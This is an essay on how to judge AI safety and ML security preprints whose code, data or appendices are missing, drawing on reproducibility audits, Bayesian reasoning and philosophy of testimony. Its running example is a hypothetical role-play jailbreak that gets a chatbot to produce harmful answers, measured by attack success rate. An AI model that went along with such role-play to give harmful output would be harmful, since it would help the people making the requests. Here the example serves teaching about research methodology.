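# How to judge AI safety preprints whose appendices, code or tables cannot be checked

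## What a preprint offers a reader, and which parts can be missing

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Machine learning preprints usually appear on arXiv, a free online archive for physics, mathematics, computer science and some related fields. Much of the research on AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, is published this way. A typical paper reports an experiment in which the authors tried an attack, a test or a training method on a language model, and gives the result in a table. Readers can get the text immediately and for free, but the authors decide whether to release the artifacts, meaning the code, data, prompts, model weights and logs on which the result depends.

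Some of these preprints cite appendices that are missing from the file, link to empty code repositories, or contain tables that don't match the text. Readers still have to decide how far to believe such a preprint, often before any referee has reviewed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's paper on training a model to reason, circulated for months before *Nature* published it in September 2025. By then, other teams had written dozens of papers that built on it.

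### What arXiv's moderators look at

arXiv does screen what it posts. Its *Submission Guidelines* describe a process that "verifies material is appropriate and topical". Volunteers who know the field look at each submission, decide whether it sits in the right category and whether working researchers would care about it, and can turn it down for plagiarism, falsified content, careless presentation or a lack of original research.

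arXiv's moderators screen papers but do not referee them. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, a moderator may screen ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. In a minute, a moderator can notice that a submission is a course project or belongs under another heading, but cannot open a repository or compare a table with the abstract. If nothing looks wrong, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts the paper.

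arXiv also expects submissions to be self-contained, so a paper that leans on an absent appendix arguably falls short of its standards, but enforcing that would take staff. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and now relies on outside peer review to filter one class of computer science submissions, review articles and position papers. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it stays on the permanent record. arXiv can withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but the ordinary remedy for a mistake is a corrected version from the authors. A place on arXiv therefore means that the paper looked like research to someone competent who glanced at it.

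### Why safety results end up as preprints, posts and company reports

Part of the explanation is that peer review serves the field badly. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel announced a journal for alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to make an AI system's aims match what people want. They write that review in the area is fragmented, that some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers, and that inertia slows existing venues. They say preprint servers and forums avoid these problems but generally give up "quality certification and institutional legitimacy".

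The Alignment Journal, which planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, will review only some of this work. It declines the papers with the tables of numbers: benchmark papers, attack results that do not engage with theory, and evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no conceptual advance. It also requires nearly every submission to be on a preprint server already, so even the papers it accepts usually appear first as preprints.

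Other results never become papers. In a forum post, *Announcing*, an OpenAI researcher introduced the company's alignment research blog and explained that the company's safety work "didn't really have a place to go", since it was often too short or informal for the main blog. The new blog's first entry, *Hello World*, likens the blog to a lab notebook, for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". That seems a sensible use of a blog, but readers can hardly expect a notebook entry to include everything needed to repeat the work. Companies also put safety results in model reports, the documents that accompany a new model, and decide what goes in them.

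### What an outsider needs in order to check a claim

Suppose some researchers claim that a role-play attack, in which the user asks a model to speak as a character with no scruples, gets harmful answers from a chatbot. They tried it on 100 harmful requests, and a second language model judged 62 of the answers to be successes. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's aim according to that judge, is 62%. To check this figure properly, an outsider needs the following.

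| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the test | "GPT" or "Claude" covers many systems that behave differently |
| All prompts, including standing instructions to the model | A small change of wording or layout can change the answer |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is | The outsider tests a more random or less random version of the same model |
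| Scoring rule, or the judge model and its prompt | One judge counts a vague half-answer as a success and another does not |
| Data (here, the 100 requests) | Nobody can tell whether the authors picked easy ones |
| Code, including the software around the model | The outsider has to guess at steps that the description leaves out |
| Raw outputs | Nobody can score the original answers afresh |
| Number of runs, with the result of each | 62 may be a typical run or the best of ten |

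Several groups have drawn up lists of this kind. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask for versions, settings, prompts and session logs, and for an open model among those tested. The 13-item checklist in the appendix to *Frontier Lag* (2026) begins with the exact identifier the provider uses, such as "claude-opus-4-7", and includes the sampling settings and the number of runs per item. The minimum requirements of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for company model reports, also cover any tools the model had, any scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) and any ceiling on resources.

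These details affect results a great deal. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that the formatting of a prompt alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They also point out that commercial models keep changing under the same version name, so even an outsider with the right identifier may be testing a different system from the one in the paper. Once the provider retires the model, the saved outputs are the only evidence left. The number of runs matters because any single run is one draw from a distribution of possible results, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) put it in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists reporting the best of many runs without the average and the spread among the field's common faults.

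Semmelrock and colleagues also use a scale from earlier work for how much a paper's authors have shared: only the description, the description with code, the description with data, or all three. A preprint with a dead link and no appendix is at the bottom of the scale, even if its authors meant to share more.

### Reproduction, reimplementation and replication

Outsiders can repeat a study in different ways, and the names for these are used inconsistently. The most useful definitions come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that the US Congress requested. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data.

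To reproduce the role-play result, the outsider downloads the authors' script and their 100 requests, runs the script on the same model with the same settings, and compares the new count with 62. If the authors saved the chatbot's answers and the judge's verdicts, the outsider can also recount those and should get exactly 62. The National Academies expect near-perfect agreement in many reproductions, but a new run may give a different count because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If the 100 attempts are independent, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of up to about 5, so it could easily explain a rerun that yields 57 but not one that yields 30. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose counting a repetition as successful when it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the individual outputs differ.

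A successful reproduction shows that the code produces the published number, but that number can still be wrong. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, Jessica describes how Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four political science studies in which a machine-learning model had beaten logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, at predicting civil war. They reproduced the published ranking of the models in all four studies, but they also found that information from the test data had leaked into the training of the models in each one. Nobody could have discovered this from the text of the papers. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the machine-learning model still won in only one study.

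Suppose the authors released no code. The outsider writes a new script from the paper's description, sets up a judge like the one it describes, and runs the script on the same 100 requests. This is called a reimplementation. It fits neither of the National Academies' definitions, because it uses the old data with new code, but it is often the only option with a preprint. If the result is 41, the authors may have made a mistake, the outsider may have misread them, or the attack may depend on a detail the authors never wrote down, and the result alone doesn't show which. A reimplementation that lands near 62 supports the paper's finding more strongly than a reproduction with the same result, because a bug in the authors' script is unlikely to recur in the new one.

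To replicate the study, the outsider tests again whether role-play gets harmful answers out of chatbots, using 100 new requests and perhaps human graders instead of the judge model. A count of 58 would support the general claim even if nobody could ever regenerate the original 62. If the count were 12, the claim would be in doubt, but the original figure might still be an accurate record of what happened with the original requests. The National Academies make the broader point that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean anything was wrong with the first study, and that someone has to investigate before concluding that there was.

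Other writers use the same words the other way round. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, introduced badges for papers that used "replicability" for work done with the original authors' materials. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also use "replicability" when the data, code and model all stay the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data. When a preprint's authors say their result "replicates", it is worth finding out what they held fixed.

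### Three families of fault

The faults that get in the way of all this fall into three families: absent material, inconsistent material and invented material.

The plainest problem is material that is missing altogether. The authors cite an appendix that is not in the file, link to a dead or empty repository, or write "code will be released" but never release it. Many of the causes are innocent. Conferences limit the number of pages, so authors move details into a supplement, upload it to the conference's review site and later post only the main paper on arXiv. According to its page on *Ancillary files*, arXiv can store code and data next to a paper, but not if the paper was submitted as a bare PDF, and the files belong to one version of the paper. Authors who post a revision can easily leave them behind. Links stop working when a student renames or closes an account. Semmelrock and colleagues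 also cite worries about intellectual property and the pressure to publish, which leaves researchers no time to tidy their code. Some authors withhold a method because they think it is dangerous. Authors are at fault when they promise code they never meant to release, cite an appendix that nobody wrote, or leave a repository empty because the code would not reproduce the published numbers.

Material is inconsistent when the reader has all the parts but they disagree. The abstract may give 62% and the table 54%, or the paper may describe five attempts per request while the code makes twenty. Often the authors reran the experiment after fixing a bug, updated the abstract and forgot the table. Authors also simplify. A reader who commented on Jessica's post complained of papers whose pseudocode, a sketch of an algorithm in near-English, did not match the algorithm the authors had used. He found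 this out only after failing to get their results, and in his experience the real algorithm had almost always been tweaked to fit the test data. That is one person's testimony, but it shows how a simplification that looks harmless can hide the step that produced the result. Authors are plainly at fault when they quote the best run in the abstract and the average in the table without telling the reader, or describe a cleaner experiment than the one they ran.

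Invented material is anything in a paper that refers to something that doesn't exist or reports something that never happened. The most familiar example is a reference to a nonexistent paper, which language models readily produce. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can now suspend authors for such references, and for notes that a model has left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Innocent causes are less common here, but a real reference may look invented because the authors merged two entries or because the cited paper changed its title between preprint and publication. Authors who let a model tidy their bibliography without checking the result have been careless, and arXiv holds them responsible for the text however they produced it, but they may well have run their experiment properly. A leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers is much worse if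 it appears beside the results table, because it suggests that there may have been no real numbers. The most serious case is a report of an experiment that the authors never ran.

### "Cannot be checked" and "false"

A claim is unverifiable when a competent outsider cannot check it from the released material, but it may still be true. The 62% in the example was either an accurate count or an inaccurate one when it was made, and a link that breaks a year later does not change that. A critic can call the figure unverifiable by showing what is missing, but needs evidence against it to call it false, such as a rerun that comes out far lower or a set of raw outputs with only 40 successes.

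Another commenter under Jessica's post says their group spent months trying to reproduce a 25-year-old statistics paper, with help from one of its authors, and failed. They never learned whether the data, the computation or something else was the cause. But the paper's ideas worked when the group applied them in other settings. The civil war researchers, by contrast, had released their code and data, so anyone could check their claims, and most of the claims did not hold up.

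Readers can judge each claim in a preprint separately. A preprint may contain a proof that any mathematician can follow line by line, and also a table of attack success rates with no prompts, judge or model version. The missing information is a reason to trust the table less, but it doesn't affect the proof.

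## How much a missing method should lower belief in a claim

A reader who finds that a preprint has no code, or that its appendix is missing, will usually trust its results a little less. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how much less. The reader starts with the odds against the claim, which are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

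new odds against = old odds against × P(fault if the claim is false) / P(fault if the claim is true)

A fault should lower belief in a paper's claim only if the fault is more common in papers with false claims than in papers with true ones. If it is twice as common, it doubles the odds that the claim is false.

### A ceiling on the weight of a common fault

Readers rarely know how often a fault occurs in papers with false claims, but that rate cannot exceed 1. So if a share s of papers with true claims show the fault, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim being false is at most 1/s.

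If the fault is "no code released" and s is 0.6, the ratio is at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. For a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance, the odds against it rise from 1 to at most 1.67, so belief falls no lower than 1/(1 + 1.67), or 37.5%. It falls that far only if every paper with a false claim lacks code. If three-quarters of them do, the ratio is 0.75/0.6, or 1.25, and belief falls to 44%.

The 0.6 comes from *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, in which Olszewski, Lu and colleagues found no code for 60% of the 744 machine-learning security papers they audited. The bound needs the rate among sound papers alone, but nobody knows which papers are sound, so the overall rate stands in for it. If researchers with false results are less willing to release code, the true s is below 0.6 and belief can fall further. Suppose half the audited papers were unsound and 70% of those lacked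 code. Then 50% of the sound ones lacked it, the ratio is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and belief falls to 42%. If instead all of the unsound half lacked code, only 20% of the sound papers would have lacked it, and belief would fall to 17%. That seems far-fetched, because the civil war studies came with code and data and most of their claims still failed. But 37.5% is only a rough floor, since it assumes that the rate among sound papers is close to the overall rate.

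The table gives the bound for faults that are more or less common among sound papers.

| Share of sound papers with the fault | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Lowest belief, starting from 50% | Lowest belief, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 37.5% | 71% |
| 30% | 3.33 | 23% | 55% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 4% |

A rare fault can therefore be strong evidence against a claim, but it need not be. Suppose a broken cross-reference leaves two question marks in place of an appendix number in one sound preprint in a hundred. If unsound ones have this fault equally often, the ratio is 1 and belief should not change, although the bound would have allowed a ratio of 100. Now suppose a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers appears beside the results table in one sound paper in a thousand and in twenty unsound ones in a thousand. The ratio is then 20,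 and belief should fall from 50% to about 5%. These rates are invented, but they show why a critic has to argue that a fault is more common in unsound papers than in sound ones, not just that it is rare in sound ones.

### Evidence against a claim, and evidence that never arrives

The points above concern what a reader can infer from the absence of code. The reader also lacks whatever support the code and data would have given the claim, and this often matters more.

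Suppose a reader thinks, before opening the role-play preprint, that there is a 30% chance that such an attack works on more than half of harmful requests. If the preprint comes with the saved outputs, the reader can recount the 62 successes, check the judge's verdicts and perhaps go up to 90%. If it comes with only the table, the reader might go up to 50%, then down to 45% on noticing that there is no code. The missing code is evidence against the claim, but it lowers the estimate by only 5 points, whereas the saved outputs would have raised it by another 40. The reader is still more confident in the claim than before opening the paper.

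If most papers in the field come without code, its absence is only weak evidence against a preprint's claims. Readers still have less reason to believe those claims than if someone had checked them.

Buckheit and Donoho, Stanford statisticians who wrote software for wavelets (a technique for analysing signals), argued in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995) that an article about computational science "is merely advertising of the scholarship". They considered the scholarship itself to be the software and the full set of instructions that produced the figures, and compared publishing results without these to announcing a theorem without its proof. They borrowed this view from the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. In *Seismology on CD-ROM*, Claerbout and Karrenbach similarly contrasted "live" documents, which readers can run, with the "dead" ones of authors who advertise their scholarship without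 really sharing it. A paper published without its code and instructions may still be accurate, but readers who have nothing else to go on have to consider who wrote it.

### What the authors' word is worth

Philosophers use the word testimony for what people learn by being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the basic worry that a speaker's word seems a weak ground for belief, because speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

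Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to believe things on authority. A reader can have good reasons to believe that an author has good reasons to believe a claim. The reader's reasons are about the author, for instance that she has the training and has done the necessary inquiry. They are not evidence for the claim, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person learns that she has evidence. If readers pass the claim on, the chain must still lead back to someone who holds the evidence, and when readers cannot verify the claim, only the author holds it.

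Hardwig thinks science could not manage without this kind of dependence. He describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, in which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. He says scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the experiment matters and something about it seems fishy.

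His remarks on bias are the most relevant to preprints. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or who may be covering up a mistake. Bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments, and colleagues who act in bad faith "will be found out". A missing method removes that safeguard. A specialist in attacks on chatbots who has a table without prompts or code is in much the same position as a layperson, and has to ask whether the authors are competent and whether they have a stake in the result.

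Philosophers often cite Hardwig's later paper (1991) for the argument that the division of labour in science makes trust necessary. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, discusses Hardwig's cases and proposes how belief on trust can be justified and even amount to knowledge. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, answers that scientists can do without trust because they can rely on each other instead. He defines trusting a scientist as acting and believing on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, and relying on her as assuming only that she is capable of having good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters when he puts them in the line-up, though he would be foolish to assume that any one of them will hit the ball, since even the best rarely do so more than 350 times in 1,000. Similarly, a lost hiker relies on a stranger who isn't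 sure of the way when he follows the stranger's directions and asks again when someone else comes along.

This seems about the right attitude to a preprint that cannot be checked. A researcher who relies on the role-play paper might spend an afternoon trying the attack, but would not build a safety argument on the 62%. Machery adds that reliance needs its own reasons, namely genuine signs that the authors are competent and mean to report on good grounds. Earlier results that other groups have confirmed are a much better sign of this than a confident abstract.

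Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, give a reason for discounting the confidence with which a paper states its conclusions. They discuss public avowals, their term for the conclusions that scientists present to other scientists in journals, talks and preprints. Their main case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays consist of pairs of particles. The theory was false and went against evidence that Bragg knew well. In 1910 he told a colleague privately that it was only the best model available and that he had no right to claim more. Dang and Bright think he behaved properly. His chief opponent, Charles Barkla, had been working with lower-energy X-rays, and physicists would not have learned that the way they produced X-rays affected the rays' energy if both men had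 not published their conflicting results.

If Dang and Bright are right, a reader cannot infer from a firmly worded conclusion that its authors believe it. But they defend stating such a conclusion only if the authors carried out the study by the proper methods of their field and would be justified in believing the conclusion if their only evidence were that study and the literature they were obliged to consult. Their argument therefore does not excuse reporting 62 successes after counting 40. It also implies that readers need to see the method more than any other part of a paper, because they need it to judge whether the authors met these conditions.

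Dang and Bright limit their argument to what scientists tell each other. Advice to governments, such as a report on climate change, must meet a different standard, and they warn that confusing the two can be disastrous. An official who treats the abstract of a safety preprint as expert advice makes this mistake.

### Probable claims that nobody has tested well

A claim can be fairly probable and still have very little evidence for it. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, bases her account of evidence on this difference. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires both that the data agree with the claim and that there be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. *Statistical Science and Philosophy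 of Science* (2014) gives a weaker version, on which agreement is not evidence for a claim if the test would very probably have produced it even if the claim were false.

Mayo's second condition is hard to assess without the method. Suppose the role-play attack works on half of all harmful requests. A single run on 100 requests will give 62 or more successes about 1% of the time, so 62 looks like good evidence that the attack works more than half the time. But suppose the authors tried 20 equally effective wordings of the attack and reported only the highest score. The chance that this score is 62 or more is about 19%. The table in the paper would look the same in both cases, and readers could learn about the other 19 attempts only from the logs or an honest description of the method.

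Mayo calls practices like this biasing selection effects, and her definition includes those that leave severity "incapable of being assessed". That describes a preprint without a method quite well, because its claim may have passed a severe test but outsiders have no way to find out. Rubin (2025) makes a related point about preregistration, which means publishing a plan before running a study. He argues that if researchers may depart from the plan, an unknown number of departures raises the rate of false positives, and so lowers severity, by an unknown amount.

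Many Bayesians reject this reasoning. They hold that the evidence data provide depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, not on what else the researchers might have done or reported. Mayo objects that data can favour a hypothesis in such a comparison without testing it at all. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90% are white by an infinite factor, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. In the same way, 62 successes are strong evidence against the idea that the chatbot always refuses, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that a judge marks every evasive answer as a success.

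A Bayesian can meet part of the objection by treating the observation as "the authors reported 62, perhaps after many attempts" instead of simply "62", which rightly changes the result. But the reader then has to estimate the probability of many attempts, and without the logs that estimate is a guess. The two schools agree more than it seems about an unverifiable claim, since the Bayesian's degree of belief rests largely on guesses about the authors and Mayo cannot assess how severely the claim was tested.

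A missing method matters most when a paper claims that something does not happen. Readers can try an attack themselves, and a few successes will show that it sometimes works. But if a paper reports that a defence stopped all 100 harmful requests, the evidence is only as good as the requests. Even if they were a fair sample of what attackers would send, a defence that fails 3% of the time would still stop all 100 about one time in twenty. If they were requests that any chatbot would refuse, the result shows almost nothing, and readers can't tell without seeing them. For this reason, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central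 claim. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, but even his upper estimate for the share of papers with such a check is 28%.

### When silence means bad news

A well-known argument in economics implies that missing code should be very strong evidence against a claim, though so far it has looked like weak evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers.

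The same reasoning applies to authors as to sellers. Suppose each author knows how likely a rerun is to confirm their paper's result, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Readers can learn a paper's chance only if its author releases the code, which takes no money or effort and cannot be faked. If nobody releases code, readers give every paper the average chance, 50%. Every author above 50% then gains by releasing. Once they do, readers lower their estimate for the remaining papers to 25%, so every author above 25% gains by releasing too. This continues until only authors with the worst papers have no reason to release, a process economists call unravelling. Readers are then right to assume that a result published without code has almost no chance of being confirmed.

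If machine-learning research worked like this, hardly any sound paper would lack code, so s would be close to zero and an empty repository would be almost conclusive evidence against a paper. That is hard to believe when 60% of the papers in the audit lack code. The argument depends on conditions that often don't hold.

Releasing code usually takes work, because authors have to tidy it, write instructions and answer questions from strangers. Suppose an author would do that work only for a gain of at least 30 points in readers' belief. Unravelling then stops at 60%, because an author at that level would get 60 minus 30 by releasing and the same 30 by staying among the silent papers, whose average is 30. So 60% of the papers have no code, as in the audit, and a reader should give each of them 30%. This is lower than the 37.5% floor because only 36% of the papers with correct results are silent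 in this example, so using the overall rate of 60% for s gives too high a figure. The 30-point threshold is invented to match the audit and isn't evidence of how much effort release really takes, but the example shows that silence can be very common and still be informative.

When readers don't penalise missing code, more authors withhold it, so readers can infer less from its absence in any one case. If readers keep giving papers without code 50% credence out of habit, releasing code is worthwhile only for authors whose claims deserve more than 80%. Four-fifths of papers then have no code, and their claims deserve 40% credence on average.

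A method that breaks every chatbot is more dangerous to publish than one that breaks none, so researchers with the strongest attack may have the best reason to withhold their prompts. In that case, a missing method would not suggest that the result is weak, and might even suggest that it is strong. But researchers whose attack barely works can give the same reason for withholding theirs.

Finally, the authors must have something they can release. Buckheit and Donoho describe how a thief at a conference stole a briefcase containing the original figures for an article by one of them. The data and equipment behind the figures belonged to a former employer, so the author could not remake them and had to abandon the article. If the thief had taken a different briefcase, the article could have been published with data that no reader could obtain, and the missing data would not have been evidence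 about whether the figures were right.

In another of their stories, a composite of two real incidents, an omission did hide bad news, as the economists' argument predicts. One of them wanted to try a method from a paper that did not give the settings. He asked its author, who admitted that he and his colleagues had forgotten which settings produced the published picture. When they tried to remake it, they got only ugly results, so they "thought it best to leave things vague". But the author told the truth when asked. Sending one person a list of prompts or a settings file takes very little effort, so if authors refuse a polite request without giving a reason, that should count against the claim more than the original omission.

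### From a visible fault to a hidden one

Readers of the paper in that story could see that the settings were missing, but not that nobody could remake one of the figures. Both problems came from poor record-keeping. Buckheit and Donoho admit to a similar problem. After spending an 18-hour day adjusting the figures for an article, they had a few hundred sheets of paper and could not easily tell the next morning which were the final versions. They thought it possible, though not likely, that they had printed some wrong ones. A team that works like this will have trouble releasing the code for its figures, and the figures may also contain mistakes.

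When faults share a cause in this way, a visible one is evidence of hidden ones. Suppose half of all teams are careful and half are careless. A careful team has a 10% chance of leaving any given visible fault in its paper and a 10% chance of having a hidden bug in its experiment. For a careless team, both chances are 50%. Before a reader looks at the paper, the chance of a hidden bug is 30%. If the abstract and the table disagree, the chance that the team is careless rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance of a hidden bug rises to 43%.

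A second visible fault adds much less. If the paper also cites a missing appendix, the chance of a hidden bug rises to 48%, and no number of further faults can raise it above 50%, because even careless teams avoid the bug half the time. Each new fault only makes it more likely that the team is careless, which the reader already suspected. Multiplying the odds afresh for every fault would give 89% after five faults, when the correct answer is about 50%. These numbers are also made up. Getting real ones would require checking the same set of papers for both visible and hidden faults.

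Double counting is even easier when one slip causes several visible faults. If the authors posted the main paper but left the supplement on a conference's review site, a critic can list the appendix, prompts, judge instructions and settings as four missing items. If each were missing from 60% of sound papers, and the critic multiplied four ratios of 1.67, the result would be 7.7, enough to lower belief from 50% to 11%. But if the four always go missing together, 60% of sound papers lack all four, and the ratio for the whole list is still at most 1.67. The safe procedure is to apply the bound once, with s as the share of sound papers that show the whole set of faults.

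Some visible faults have causes that are unlikely to have affected the experiment. A link that broke because a student closed an account two years later is no reason to doubt the paper's tables. An invented reference may be a reason to doubt them if the authors let a language model write parts of the paper without checking them, because they could have treated their numbers the same way. arXiv's view is that a reader who finds signs of such unchecked text "can't trust anything in the paper", but that inference is sound only for the parts that the same carelessness could have affected.

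## Audits of what security papers release and whether it runs

The finding that 60% of machine-learning security papers have no code comes from a much larger audit by Olszewski and colleagues at the University of Florida. They tried to collect every paper from 2013 to 2022 at the four leading security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS) that trained a machine-learning model and reported a measured result for it. They found 744 papers, noted what each one described and released, and tried to run all the code they could get. The work took about eight person-years.

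These papers are only a rough guide to AI safety preprints, because many use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, and all had passed peer review. Referees had probably asked some authors for missing details, so unreviewed preprints may well be worse.

### What the papers described and released

Two reviewers assessed each paper. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They checked how fully the authors described their training procedure and their hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network.

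| | Fully described | Partly described | Not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 312 (42%) | 165 (22%) | 267 (36%) |
| Training procedure | 410 (55%) | 166 (22%) | 168 (23%) |

Missing hyperparameters matter most when a paper also lacks code, because an outsider with neither cannot reimplement the work faithfully. If the two omissions were unrelated, about 21% of the papers, or 160, would lack both. The true figure is probably higher, since a careless team is likely to leave out more than one thing.

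About 28% of the papers used only public data. The rest were split almost evenly between those whose authors released the data they had collected and those whose authors did not. Of the 269 papers whose data the auditors could not get, 243 gave no reason. The others mostly mentioned personal information or commercial ownership. There are good reasons to withhold data, and authors can state them in one sentence. When they don't, readers cannot tell whether the authors are protecting people's privacy or just neglected to upload a file.

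The auditors found code for 298 papers. As well as using links in the text, they searched for each title online and looked through the authors' websites. In one case the only link to the artifact was in a Twitter thread. "No code" in this audit therefore means that a persistent outsider failed to find any, although the auditors accept that they may have missed some.

### What happened when the auditors ran the code

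The auditors followed the authors' instructions and spent up to an hour setting up and debugging each artifact. They stopped any model training after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure, and when they got more than one outcome they kept the most favorable.

| Outcome | Share of the 298 artifacts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran, but lacked arguments, files or outputs | 22% |
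| Ran and gave different results | 4% |
| Ran and gave the reported results | 20% |

The published counts add up to slightly more than 298, but the discrepancy hardly changes the result. Of the 744 papers, 59 (8%) had code that ran and gave the reported results.

That figure is weak evidence of how many of the papers were right. The auditors could compare results with the paper for only 70 artifacts, and 59 of those (84%) matched. The other papers' results might be equally sound or much worse. Authors who make their code easy to run may also be more careful with their experiments, so we can't assume that the 84% holds for the other papers.

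Most of the failures had ordinary causes, most commonly software that had changed since the authors wrote their code. Some artifacts needed TensorFlow 1, a version of the machine-learning library that the standard installer no longer provides. Others called functions from files that the authors had never uploaded. One contained more than 70 files with no instructions, and its main file consisted entirely of disabled code. Another was supposed to show a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". A third had clear instructions but no data, and collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. In a 2024 talk, *Well, It Worked on My Computer*, Olszewski mentioned an artifact whose authors had left reproducing the experiments as an exercise for the reader.

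The auditors' rules could make papers look either less or more reproducible than they are. An hour is not long to repair someone else's eight-year-old program, and a specialist who needed the result would spend days on it. Stopping training after ten hours could also make a sound result look wrong. But a margin of 5% is generous when the published figure is high. If authors report that a malware detector is 99% accurate and a rerun gives 94.1%, the result counts as reproduced, even though the detector made about six times as many mistakes in the rerun.

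### Empty and promised repositories

Olszewski counted eight papers out of 744 (about 1%) that promised code in the future or linked to an empty repository, in some cases years after publication. The bound on the likelihood ratio for a fault this rare is about 93, but nobody knows whether those eight papers were any less sound than the rest.

The 1% also does not apply to new preprints. The auditors looked at papers up to ten years old, so any author who meant to release the code had had time to do it. A preprint posted last week with the words "code will be released" belongs to a much larger group of papers, some of whose authors will upload everything next month. Missing code therefore means little when the promise is fresh and more after a year or two.

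False claims that data are available seem to be more common. In *Data to Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Crowder, Lu and colleagues examined 948 papers from 2019 to 2023 that presented a new dataset as a main contribution. Even among these, 60% did not say whether others could get the data. The team then tried to get the data from the 189 papers on security and internet measurement that said it was public. They could get nothing for 20 of them (11%). The linked page or repository did not contain the data in 11 cases, the link was broken or restricted in 6, the paper gave no link in 2, and the compressed files would not open in 1.

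Crowder and colleagues looked up the 17 bad links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see whether the data had ever been there. One link seems to have worked in October 2021 and was broken by February 2022. Another was already broken in its only snapshot, from 2023. A third led to a now-empty repository that had once held source code but no data. The archive had no copies of the remaining 14. Any reader of a preprint can do this check in a few minutes, but it usually won't show whether the authors lost something or never posted it.

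Available data may still be useless to outsiders. Two reviewers could not understand 18% of the security datasets they obtained, even when they consulted the paper, often because nobody had explained the column headings or codes. Some instruction files had contained a "TODO" note for several years.

### Whether artifact evaluation made a difference

Some conferences offer an artifact evaluation after accepting a paper. The authors submit their code and data to a committee, which tries to run them and awards badges for artifacts that are available, that work, or that reproduce the published results. In 2020, USENIX Security became the first of the four leading security conferences to introduce this. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether authors had become more likely to release code since then.

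They used a permutation test, which shuffles the data at random between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. This happened in 6.8% of 10,000 shuffles (p = 0.068), which is about how often a rise that large would turn up if the date made no difference. The team had decided to treat p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 as only suggestive, and 0.068 is above that range, so they wrote that they accepted the hypothesis of no difference. In his talk a year later, Olszewski said that they had failed to reject it, which is better wording because the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

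The team appear to have shuffled ten yearly figures, seven from before 2020 and three from 2020 onward. There are 120 ways to pick three years out of ten, and a p-value of 0.068 corresponds to about eight of them. Even if the last three years had been the best three of the decade, the p-value, counted in the usual way, would have been 1/120, or 0.008, which is still above the team's significance threshold of 0.005.

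The comparison also included the wrong papers. Of the four conferences, only USENIX Security had artifact evaluation between 2020 and 2022, and the other three supplied more than two-thirds of the papers in the audit. The average over all four would therefore have hidden much of any increase in code release that evaluation caused at USENIX Security. Even a clear increase would have been hard to attribute to evaluation, since more and more authors were releasing code anyway.

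After three years, the test had not shown whether artifact evaluation works. The team noticed that code from USENIX Security papers ran more often if the authors had submitted it for evaluation, but they regarded this as anecdotal. Authors whose code works are also more likely to submit it, which could explain the difference.

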